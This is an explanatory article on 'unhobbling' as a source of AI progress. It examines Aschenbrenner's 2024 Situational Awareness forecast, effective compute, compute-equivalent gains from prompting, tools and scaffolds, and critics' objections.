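# Unhobbling as a category of AI progress in capability forecasts

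## What unhobbling means and how AI progress is measured

Unhobbling means removing limits that keep a language model from using abilities it already has. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the term in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his series Situational Awareness, where he made a comparison much like this one. A person who must multiply 47 by 86 instantly will usually get it wrong. With pencil and paper, the same person can multiply 47 by 80 and then by 6, and add 3,760 to 282 to get 4,042. The person already knew how to multiply, and the paper removed a limit on using that knowledge.

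Unhobbling means removing a limit that comes from how people use a model or how it was trained to respond, so that the model can apply ability it supposedly already has. Such limits include having to answer without working through the steps, having no calculator or web browser, and being able to handle only a few pages of text at a time.

The word "supposedly" is needed because it is hard to confirm that a model had an ability before its performance improved. Most adults learned multiplication at school, so nobody doubts that they had the ability before they were given paper. A model has no school record, so the main evidence of its ability is its performance, which is what changed. The paper also contributes to the calculation by holding the 3,760 while the person works out the 282. One observer might credit the answer to the person, another to the person and the paper together.

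Aschenbrenner counted unhobbling as a third source of AI progress, alongside more computation and more efficient algorithms. Forecasters add these sources together, so omitting unhobbling makes a forecast too low if it is a separate source, while adding it counts the same gains twice if the other two sources already include it.

### From training to use

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides its development into stages. The most expensive is pre-training, in which the model processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts its weights to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. The base model has learned a great deal about language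 and the world, but it only continues text. If someone types in a question, it may answer or it may write five more questions in the same style.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Post-training was once a light finishing stage. It has become critical and costly since late 2024, according to Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

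Inference is the use of a finished model. The weights normally stay fixed, and the computation needed to produce an answer is called inference compute, or test-time compute. Longer answers take more of it, as does a chain of thought, the series of intermediate steps that a model can write before its final answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference a chain of thought can make with a riddle about something that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model that replied directly said "sugar cube", while one that wrote out its reasoning checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each line of the riddle and settled on the coffee bean. Reasoning models are models that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought by default.

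On its own, a model only produces output such as text. To search the web or run code, it needs a scaffold (some writers say "harness"), which is ordinary software around the model. When the model writes a request for a search, the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text the model processes next. The scaffold can also keep notes between steps, supply standing instructions and make the model try again after an error. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Many published test scores are for systems, even when people quote them as scores for models.

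### Enhancement, elicitation and overhang

Discussions of unhobbling also use the terms enhancement, elicitation and overhang. If a person is doing a sum without paper, the paper would be an enhancement, and handing it over would be unhobbling. An examiner who tries paper, an abacus and extra time to find the best the person can do is doing elicitation. The marks the person loses for lack of paper are an overhang.

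The survey *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "post-training enhancement" for any technique that improves a model after its initial training. It sorts these techniques into tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. The term refers to when a technique is applied, regardless of why it works. For example, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers is a post-training enhancement, but it may well teach the model mathematics it had never learned, which would be a gain without unhobbling in the strict sense.

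Goemans and colleagues exclude both pre-training and standard post-training from "non-model gains", which cover three things: extra inference compute, bespoke additions such as scaffolds or narrow fine-tuning, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. Their definition counts the training from human ratings that turned base models into usable chatbots as part of the model, whereas Aschenbrenner treats it as a leading case of unhobbling. Restricted assets fit his idea poorly, because access to secret data gives a model something new to work with. Writers who use different definitions can therefore report different totals for progress "outside the model" even if they agree on all the facts.

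Elicitation is the work of evaluators, the people who test what a model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses the term for practices that uncover the full range of what people can achieve with a model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it more exactly, for tests of dangerous abilities, as finding the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. Elicitation uses the same techniques as unhobbling, but evaluators want to measure one model at one date, while developers who unhobble a model want a better product. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that there will always be some further way to improve the score, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. Goemans and colleagues see developers responding by shifting from asking what a model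 can do at all to asking what a person with given resources could get out of it in a given time.

"Capability overhang" is the loosest of these expressions. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2023) that the model had an overhang because nobody, not even its developer, knew the full extent of its abilities. An overhang in this sense shrinks only as people discover what the model can do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the phrase for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. Teaching users could close that gap without changing a model or a scaffold. Aschenbrenner uses "test-time compute overhang" in a third sense, for the improvement he expected if models could make good use of far longer chains of thought. That improvement also required further training, so he was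 predicting what developers could build.

### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Because the numbers are huge and grow by multiplication, forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, two are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three (the square root of ten, 3.16). This lets forecasters add OOMs instead of multiplying factors. OOMs also suit the subject because scaling laws, the regularities that researchers have found between training compute and performance, tie steady improvement to repeated multiplication of compute.

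Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old level with a third of the compute, it is three times as efficient. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains in its newsletter how this combines with the size of the training run:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

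Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10^24 FLOP. This year's model gets 10 times as much, 10^25 FLOP, and its algorithms are 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30, so the new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the growth is about 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Epoch AI warns that this formula is too simple. It assumes that a better algorithm cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, but some innovations may be worth more in a large training run than in a small one. The term "algorithmic" can also mislead, because the same factor includes gains from better training data. Anson Ho adds, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, that the estimate depends on which test and level of performance the researcher holds fixed. In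 one study of image recognition, the choice of level alone could change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten. The direction of the comparison may also matter, because the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024 can differ from the compute that 2024 algorithms would save in matching those of 2020.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute was a measure for better training. To put prompts, tools and scaffolds on the same scale, Davidson and colleagues work out how much more training would have produced the same improvement. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, and define it in four steps:

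1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the technique.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

All of these models should use their training compute as efficiently as possible, since a badly trained one would distort the ratio. In an example with invented numbers, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 40% on a test, and a new way of prompting raises its score to 47%. Without that prompting, a model would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to score 47%, so the CEG is 5, or about 0.7 OOMs.

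Step 3 is the weak point, because usually nobody has trained the larger model. One way round this is to look for a lower bound: if a small model with the technique beats a plain model that took eight times as much training compute, the CEG is above 8. Another is to assume that scores rise by a constant number of points with each OOM of compute. If that slope is s points per OOM and the technique adds g points, then

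CEG = 10^(g/s)

With the toy numbers, g is 7 and s is 10, so the CEG is 10^0.7, or about 5. On a test where tenfold compute adds only 2 points, the same 7-point improvement gives a CEG of 10^3.5, or more than 3,000. A huge CEG can therefore simply mean that extra training hardly helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure fails when no amount of pre-training can match the technique. For example, pre-training alone never lets a bare model open a web page, so no C′ exists for a task that requires browsing.

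Even an accurate CEG can overstate the value of an improvement. More training compute tends to improve a model on most tasks, while a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic, so a CEG of 5 on one test is usually worth less than five times the training compute. CEG also leaves out the cost of running the model. A method that generates a hundred answers and submits the best one may have a high CEG but make each submitted answer about a hundred times as expensive.

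Another measure, the time horizon, does not use compute. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The unit is easy to understand, but the test covers the model and its scaffold together, so a longer horizon alone does not show which of them improved.

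### What a case has to settle

Any claim that unhobbling is a separate source of progress raises four questions. The most obvious is how large the gain is, including how far a gain on one test carries over to other work.

Double counting is harder to rule out. A CEG of 5 and an efficiency gain of 3 are both multiples of training compute, but multiplying them is valid only if they describe different improvements, which the definitions do not guarantee. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner treats both as algorithmic progress but separates improvements that make a better base model from those that unlock what a base model can do. Epoch AI counts the arrival of reasoning models as software progress, along with better network designs.

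Someone can hand over the sheet of paper only once, so a forecaster who projects that gain forward every year will be wrong. But a teacher can spend years improving the methods used on it.

The last question is whether the ability was there before. If a technique only exposes what a model could already do, then models already in public use may have abilities that their developers never tested. There is no agreed test for this. In the replies to *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one sceptic would not count an ability as already present if it took an enormous amount of inference compute. The sceptic also objected that an elaborate prompt for one particular task contains human thought, which reduces the share of the work that the model does.

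## The 2024 forecast that made unhobbling a third source of progress

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) tried to forecast when developers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a system able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that they would have one by 2027. To make this forecast, he estimated how many orders of magnitude of effective compute separated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from GPT-4 (2023), then asked whether the next four years would bring as large an increase.

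He also compared GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. On this scale, another jump of the same size would lead to models that outperform people with PhDs. His argument that such a model could also hold a job relied separately on unhobbling.

### Two kinds of algorithmic progress

Aschenbrenner called algorithmic progress that makes a better base model "within-paradigm" and called unhobbling "paradigm-expanding/application-expanding" progress. Unhobbling often costs only a small fraction of what pre-training does.

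It is fairly easy to tell unhobbling from efficiency by where an improvement enters the process. Once a developer has finished pre-training and frozen the base model, anything that makes its answers better counts as unhobbling. Efficiency covers changes that would have produced a better base model for the same money.

Aschenbrenner uses the word "unlock" throughout, which also implies that the base model already had the ability. He gives little direct support for this. In a footnote, he points out that models trained only to predict text form rich internal representations, for example of whether a passage is positive or negative in tone, but use them just to predict more text. This makes hidden ability plausible in general, but it does not show that any particular technique works by releasing it.

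### The count

The table sets out the estimates in Situational Awareness.

| Source of progress | Long-run rate | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 0.5 OOMs a year | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 0.5 OOMs a year | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Sum of these two | about 1 OOM a year | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
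| Unhobbling | none given | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The past compute figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner based his projections of future compute on spending. He considered another 2 orders of magnitude very likely by the end of 2027, because a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars would provide them. He called 3 orders of magnitude plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

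Efficiency is harder to observe, since the leading developers stopped publishing their methods. The longest record is for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. Four years at this rate would give 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner set his lower figure for the GPT-2 to GPT-4 period at 1 OOM because he counted only about two years of new methods. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022.

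Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, or about 130,000 minutes, a leading developer in 2027 could repeat that training in roughly a minute.

The best guess is a little higher than the two trend lines would give. Half an OOM a year from each source adds up to 4 OOMs over four years, so reaching 5 requires the larger of the two clusters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* (2024) includes a recalculation by the researcher Davidad. He used Epoch AI's growth rates of 4.1 times a year for compute and 3 times for algorithms, or about 1.1 OOMs a year combined. This moved the date from the end of 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a difference that Davidad treated as a joke. The conclusion is therefore not very sensitive to the exact slopes. The low end of the range matters more, because 3 OOMs would be only half to two-thirds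 of the earlier jump.

### The part without a total

At the start of the essay, Aschenbrenner proposed to trace all three sources of progress in units of effective compute, but he did so for only two. The graph at the centre of his argument covers only base models and, as he noted in the caption, leaves out unhobbling. A later graph stacks all three sources, but he labelled it a rough illustration.

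In the text he judged the gains from unhobbling to be "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" to those from compute and efficiency. This estimate is imprecise because, between GPT-2 and GPT-4, compute grew by up to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and efficiency by as little as 1. A gain of similar size could be anything from tenfold to ten-thousandfold. Including it would raise the total for that period from 4.5 to 6 OOMs to between 5.5 and 10.

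Aschenbrenner also suggested that efficiency and unhobbling together may account for a majority of the gains on the current trend. At his annual rates, compute and efficiency contribute half an OOM each, so any gain from unhobbling would make this true. On his figures for GPT-2 to GPT-4, however, compute contributed 1.5 to 3 OOMs more than efficiency, and unhobbling would have to exceed that gap. He gave no total for unhobbling over that period.

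There is a reasonable case for leaving unhobbling out of the sum. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, describes the forecast as two annual rates plus "discrete" unhobbling gains, and a discrete gain has no annual rate to extrapolate. Aschenbrenner himself wrote of step-changes. Leaving them out also makes the 5 OOMs easier to defend, because the figure then doesn't depend on a guess about prompts and tools.

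But his conclusion depends on unhobbling, the part he left out. He expected the model of 2027 to be an agent that could plan, correct its own errors and work alone for weeks, and he warned readers against imagining it as merely a much smarter ChatGPT. More effective compute would make the model more intelligent, and unhobbling would let it use that intelligence to do a job. He defined AGI as doing an engineer's entire job, so his forecast requires both, but the straight lines on his graph are evidence only for the growth in effective compute.

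### The examples and their numbers

To show that the gains were large, Aschenbrenner reviewed techniques that developers already used by 2024. The oldest is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. He cited OpenAI's InstructGPT study, where raters liked the answers of a small model with RLHF as much as those of a model more than 100 times (2 OOMs) larger without it. But the study measured preference, and a base model that responds to a question with more questions will lose that comparison however much it knows. The result is good evidence that RLHF made models usable, but weaker evidence about how well they could reason.

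He put the gain from chain of thought at the equivalent of more than a tenfold increase in effective compute, but only on mathematics and reasoning problems. He gave no effective-compute figure for any other individual technique on his list.

Aschenbrenner cited two test results for scaffolding. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in a simple scaffold beat GPT-4 without one. On SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a software agent from the start-up Cognition, solved 14% to 23%. He added that he did not know how well Devin worked in practice. He gave no figure for tools such as a web browser or code execution, and only asked readers to imagine people working without calculators or computers.

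Context length is the amount of text a model can handle, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 32,000 in GPT-4 and more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and a grammar in its context, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Aschenbrenner argued that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant context can outperform a much larger one with 4,000, and that longer context therefore works like a gain in compute.

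Aschenbrenner's last example was the series of updates to GPT-4 after its release. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, credited the improvement to better post-training. GPT-4's score rose from about 50% to 72% on MATH, a test of high-school competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. It also gained nearly 100 points on a leaderboard where users compare the answers of two models. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the same gap separated Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku from its Claude 3 Opus, which cost about 50 times as much. On the usual Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons, which is a clear improvement but smaller than the price ratio suggests.

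For a more general figure, he used the range of 5 to 30 times from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. He also cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which the success rate with one GPT-4 base model rose from 5% to nearly 40%.

These numbers are strong evidence that something other than bigger base models was improving the results. They cannot be added up, because one is a ratio of model sizes, another is a ratio of compute, and others are percentages, tokens or leaderboard points. The techniques also overlap, since most scaffolds use chain of thought and post-training updates can include more RLHF. Multiplying the hundredfold gain by the tenfold one would count some of the improvement twice and mix a measure of what raters like with a measure of correct answers.

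### Three steps to a coworker

For the years to 2027, Aschenbrenner listed remaining handicaps, such as the lack of long-term memory, and described three steps that would turn a chatbot into what he called an agent-coworker.

He called the first the onboarding problem. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new employee five minutes into the job, who has not yet read the company's documents or code or met the team. The employee is of little use that day but becomes quite useful within a month. Very long context might let a company onboard a model in the same way.

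The second was longer thinking. GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning before it went off track or got stuck. Aschenbrenner treated each token as a word of inner monologue and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week of thinking comes to 240,000 tokens.

| Tokens of reasoning | Comparable human working time | Increase in test-time compute |
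|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | a few minutes | ChatGPT in 2024 |
| Thousands | half an hour | +1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | half a workday | +2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | a workweek | +3 OOMs |
| Millions | several months | +4 OOMs |

The rate of 100 tokens a minute is a loose assumption, and critics noted that human thought involves far more than inner monologue. If a minute of thinking equaled 1,000 tokens, a workweek would take 2.4 million tokens and move to the bottom row of the table. The table is best read as an illustration of how much progress remained.

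The third step was to use a computer as an office worker does, by joining video calls, reading shared documents, sending messages and running ordinary software. Aschenbrenner thought this was the most straightforward of the three steps and expected models that process images as well as text to manage it soon. After all three steps, a company could use a "drop-in remote worker". He wrote that this would probably require a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, but possibly not a much better one. He also predicted that such a worker would be far easier to integrate than earlier models.

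Only some of this fits the idea of releasing ability a model already has. Onboarding gives the model information it lacked, much as the Kalamang grammar did, though the model must already be able to learn from documents. Whether longer thinking fits is less clear. In the main text Aschenbrenner wrote that the model had most of the raw capabilities and needed to learn "a few extra skills", perhaps through a small amount of reinforcement learning. In a footnote he explained that it lacked those skills because the internet contains hardly any records of someone's complete reasoning over a month of work, so developers would need a new kind of training. On this account the model must learn to combine capabilities it already has, and the result could be called either an old ability or a new one.

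### What a board game contributes

Longer thinking is also the only future step that Aschenbrenner converted into training compute. He took the conversion from research on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides.

Jones (2021) trained programs to play Hex with the AlphaZero method. Each program contains a neural network that suggests moves and judges positions, and a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. More training improves the network, and more test-time compute lets the search examine more positions before each move. A weakly trained program that looks far ahead can therefore play as well as a strongly trained one that barely looks ahead. Jones found that a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well.

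A factor of 15 is about 1.2 OOMs, so the conversion is

equivalent training OOMs = test-time OOMs ÷ 1.2

Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of 4 OOMs. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives about 3.3, which Aschenbrenner rounded to 3. He compared this with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which is consistent with his other figures. Training compute grew by 1.5 to 2 OOMs between those two models, and he estimated that better algorithms contributed about as much again.

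An extra 3 OOMs would greatly increase a forecast of 5, but Aschenbrenner made the addition conditional on several assumptions.

One is that the exchange rate for language tasks is close to the rate for Hex. The Hex experiments did not test this, and Jones acknowledged that the relationship might be specific to the game. The estimated gain is sensitive to the rate. If an OOM of training were worth 2 OOMs of thinking, the gain would be 2 OOMs rather than 3, and if it were worth 4 OOMs of thinking, the gain would be 1 OOM.

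Aschenbrenner also applied the result beyond the range Jones tested. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, or 2.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs), on boards of up to 9×9, while Aschenbrenner applied the result to 4 OOMs. Playing strength in Hex also followed an S-shaped curve against compute, flattening out as programs approached perfect play, so more compute for training or search eventually adds little. A language task may have no such ceiling, or it may have a much lower one if the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by thinking longer.

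A Hex program's search also differs from a language model's reasoning in text. The program knows the rules exactly, can only examine legal moves, and every line of play ends with a winner. It can use 512 positions as readily as 5. A language model can make an early mistake and build on it for thousands of tokens, as Aschenbrenner reported GPT-4 did. The conversion begins to apply only after new training has taught the model to use the extra tokens well, so some of the 3 OOMs should be credited to that training.

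Converting the extra thinking into equivalent training compute also leaves out running costs. At a constant price per token, an answer that uses 4 OOMs more tokens costs 10,000 times as much. That could be worth paying for an important research problem, but it would rule out most everyday uses.

The Hex result shows that thinking time can substitute for training under some conditions, and that the tradeoff can be regular enough to measure. It gives no particular reason to expect 3 OOMs in language.

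### What Aschenbrenner conceded

Aschenbrenner introduced unhobbling as the hardest of the three categories to quantify and admitted that it was difficult to place on the same scale as the others. Near the end of the essay, he wrote that the forecast could fail because unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped, leaving the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers. He also thought a simple advance in longer thinking could bring AGI sooner than he forecast.

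In an addendum, he wrote in brackets that unhobblings are "likely finite". He was explaining why progress should slow in the 2030s, when spending can no longer grow as fast and researchers have found the easier algorithms. The remark is compatible with his forecast, which needs unhobbling to continue only until the end of 2027, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the third part of his decomposition indefinitely.

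He also made a stronger claim for unhobbling on the website than in the PDF dated 6 June 2024. On the website he credited it with making models useful, while in the PDF he called it "a huge part" of what had made them useful.

### Early objections

Many of the first critics objected to describing models' abilities by school age. In the responses that Mowshowitz collected, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, accepted that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because nobody knew how far away it was. He did not dispute the straight line, but he objected to the labels on the vertical axis, which turn amounts of compute into levels of human ability. Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of Twitch, thought that using those labels meant assuming the conclusion. In his view, GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any high-school student but less ability to handle new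 problems than a preschooler.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this. He called the comparison with children highly imperfect and acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven. He argued that most of its limitations came from obvious handicaps that unhobbling could remove, and that the raw intelligence was mostly there. The school ages therefore depend on unhobbling, even though the graph that shows them excludes it. A reader who doubts that GPT-4 had the underlying intelligence of a high-school student has little reason to accept the graph's placement of the next level.

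Other critics objected that this lets a model's defenders blame any failure on a handicap that nobody has removed yet. The objection seems right for the statement about GPT-4's raw intelligence, because no failure by GPT-4 could have refuted it. It is weaker against the forecast, because Aschenbrenner named specific handicaps, described the worker that would result from removing them and set a deadline, and each of those can turn out wrong.

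Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, also quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that attempts to build agents with GPT-4 had accomplished nothing because the model was very bad at reasoning and planning. "Nothing" was too strong if Devin's results on SWE-bench were sound. But solving up to 23% of software tasks was a long way from working alone for weeks as an employee does, and the essay contained no experiment that could show whether a model was unable to plan or lacked the right scaffold.

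Some objected that orders of magnitude (OOMs) are an invented unit. This is wrong for training compute, since anyone with the records can count the operations. Researchers can roughly estimate efficiency as a ratio. The objection is stronger for unhobbling, where the unit is defined but Aschenbrenner never arrived at a total, and for any conversion of OOMs into levels of intelligence.

Critics also made a narrower objection that longer context and better post-training are poor examples because they involve training and so do not simply unlock an old model. They are right about context length, since the million-token window came with a different model, built by Google, and GPT-3 never received one. The GPT-4 updates and the METR tests are better evidence because the base model stayed the same, although the later training may still have taught it something.

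Critics also argued that none of the techniques would let a model notice what it does not know and plan how to learn it, as a small child can. Aschenbrenner saw a gap here too. He observed in another footnote that people practise what they read until it becomes a lasting skill, while a model that learns Kalamang from its context has no comparable way to store what it learned in its weights. He hoped that synthetic data and reinforcement learning would provide one. But he treated this as a problem for better training methods, in his discussion of the training data shortage, and his onboarding step adds only a longer context. If a remote worker turns out to need lasting learning, his three steps are incomplete.

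Mowshowitz, who had discussed a draft with Aschenbrenner, judged the forecast separately from the term "unhobbling". He disliked the implication that the abilities had been inside the model all along, but gave a 90% chance that further scaffolding would help "a lot", a phrase he admitted could mean many things. He gave an 85% chance that the trends in inputs would continue for a while, but only about a 50% chance that they would translate into abilities roughly as Aschenbrenner expected. He was unsure whether the terminology made much difference. It probably makes little difference to predictions of what products will do by a certain date, but it matters more when judging how long the gains can last.

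In autumn 2025, *Retrospective Book Review*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, reported on a group of friends who had spent the summer reading the essay. The reviewer found the base models disappointing, especially OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but thought unhobbling was going very well, since the reasoning model o3 seemed a leap at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The reviewer then raised a problem that the first critics had missed, asking whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump he predicted arrived on time but came entirely from unhobbling.

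He would have been right about the outcome, but his count would have been wrong because the 5 OOMs were supposed to come from better base models. The reviewer also relayed Epoch AI's explanation for GPT-4.5, that developers had shifted compute from pre-training to post-training. If so, that shift explains both the disappointing base model and the impressive reasoning model. Chips used for reinforcement learning are not available at the same time for a larger pre-training run, so a forecaster who projects full growth in both counts some of the same chips twice.

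## A 2023 survey that converted enhancements into training compute

The most general figure Aschenbrenner gave for unhobbling, a gain of 5 to 30 times, came from a survey that Davidson and colleagues published in December 2023. Forecasters had spent years measuring the growth of training compute but had paid little attention to improvements made after training. The survey was the first systematic attempt to measure a range of these improvements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as an enhancement does.

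Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They picked 14 techniques from published research and calculated the gains from scores that other researchers had reported, usually in a single paper for each technique. They sorted the techniques into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something like a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model, for example by adding a few solved problems or asking for step-by-step reasoning.
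- Scaffolding enhancements split a task into many calls to the model and pass notes and feedback between them.
- Solution-choice enhancements produce several answers and pick one, either by majority vote or with a second model as grader.
- Data enhancements supply better material for fine-tuning, such as cleaned scientific papers or explanations written by a larger model.

The types overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several answers and choose among them.

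### Gains as lower bounds

For most techniques, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model that used the technique and outscored a larger model that did not. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Toolformer's training took about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and GPT-3's about 3.1 × 10^23, or 20 times as much. Because the smaller model won, the gain from tool use on those tests is equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

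This is a lower bound because nobody tested a plain model large enough to match Toolformer. The estimate also assumes that the two models are otherwise alike, but Toolformer and GPT-3 differ in more than size. Davidson and colleagues list this as one of two estimates that compare models from different families.

The table gives six of the survey's results. The one-time cost is the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute. The running cost is the compute used per answer, as a multiple of what it was before the enhancement.

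| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; over 7 on question answering; none on translation | about 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT (GPT-3 with a web browser) | over 13 on one question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Chain of thought | over 9 on several tests | none | up to 10× |
| LATS agent | over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | none | about 80× |
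| Verification (a trained grader picks from 100 answers) | over 26 on one maths test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on instruction following; over 130 on a few other tests; none on many | about 0.3% | 1× |

Fine-tuning takes little compute in every row, but the compute needed to run the model varies widely. Verification multiplies that compute by 200 because the model writes 100 answers and the grader then reads all of them.

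Some of the bounds are weaker than they look. The WebGPT figure of 13 comes from a comparison in which using eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Every model in that comparison had the browser, so the figure measures the value of extra demonstrations.

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) has a model try several actions at each step, check the results and continue from the most promising one. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9% on HumanEval, which the survey counts as better than plain GPT-4. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos list four published HumanEval scores for plain GPT-4: 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS beats the first three and falls just short of the fourth. The LATS developers also confirmed to them that the method multiplies the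 running cost by about 168, twice the survey's estimate. LATS may be the "simple scaffolding" that Aschenbrenner cited in *Situational Awareness*, but it is complex and expensive to run.

### Eight points from process feedback

Where no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They used this method for an improved kind of verification.

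The grader in ordinary verification learns to predict whether a final answer is right, so it can learn to score bad reasoning highly when that reasoning reaches the right answer by luck. Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark every step of the sample solutions and trained the grader on those marks. This process feedback raised the score on MATH by about 8 points over ordinary verification.

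To convert the 8 points, Davidson and colleagues used a larger model with about 200 times the training compute. With the older grading method, the smaller model scored 52% and the larger one 72%, so 200 times the compute bought 20 points. If each point always costs the same factor, one point costs 200^(1/20), or about 1.3 times the compute, and eight points cost

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The gain is therefore about 8, which matches the number of points only by coincidence. The estimate is rough because a straight line fits any two scores perfectly. But 60% lies between the two measured scores, so the calculation does not extrapolate.

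The survey puts the one-time compute for process feedback at 0.001% of training compute. This excludes human labour, which was the main expense. People marked 800,000 steps, which at five seconds a step would take more than 1,100 hours.

### A gain of 1.2 million

The same method fails on Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model. Google researchers fine-tuned it on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, which they had cleaned without removing the mathematical notation. They also used majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits the most common answer. The table shows the gains on four tests that Davidson and colleagues calculated using a straight line.

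| Test | Gain from fine-tuning alone | Gain with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple choice) | 5 | 12 |

The same techniques are equivalent to 6 times the training compute on one maths test and 1.2 million times on another, MATH. Minerva improved greatly on MATH, but most of the difference arises because plain PaLM improved only slightly on that test as it grew. The method divides Minerva's improvement by the slope of PaLM's and raises 10 to the result. For MATH, the exponent is about 6.1. If PaLM's slope were a fifth steeper, the exponent would be about 5.1 and the gain would drop to about 120,000 times.

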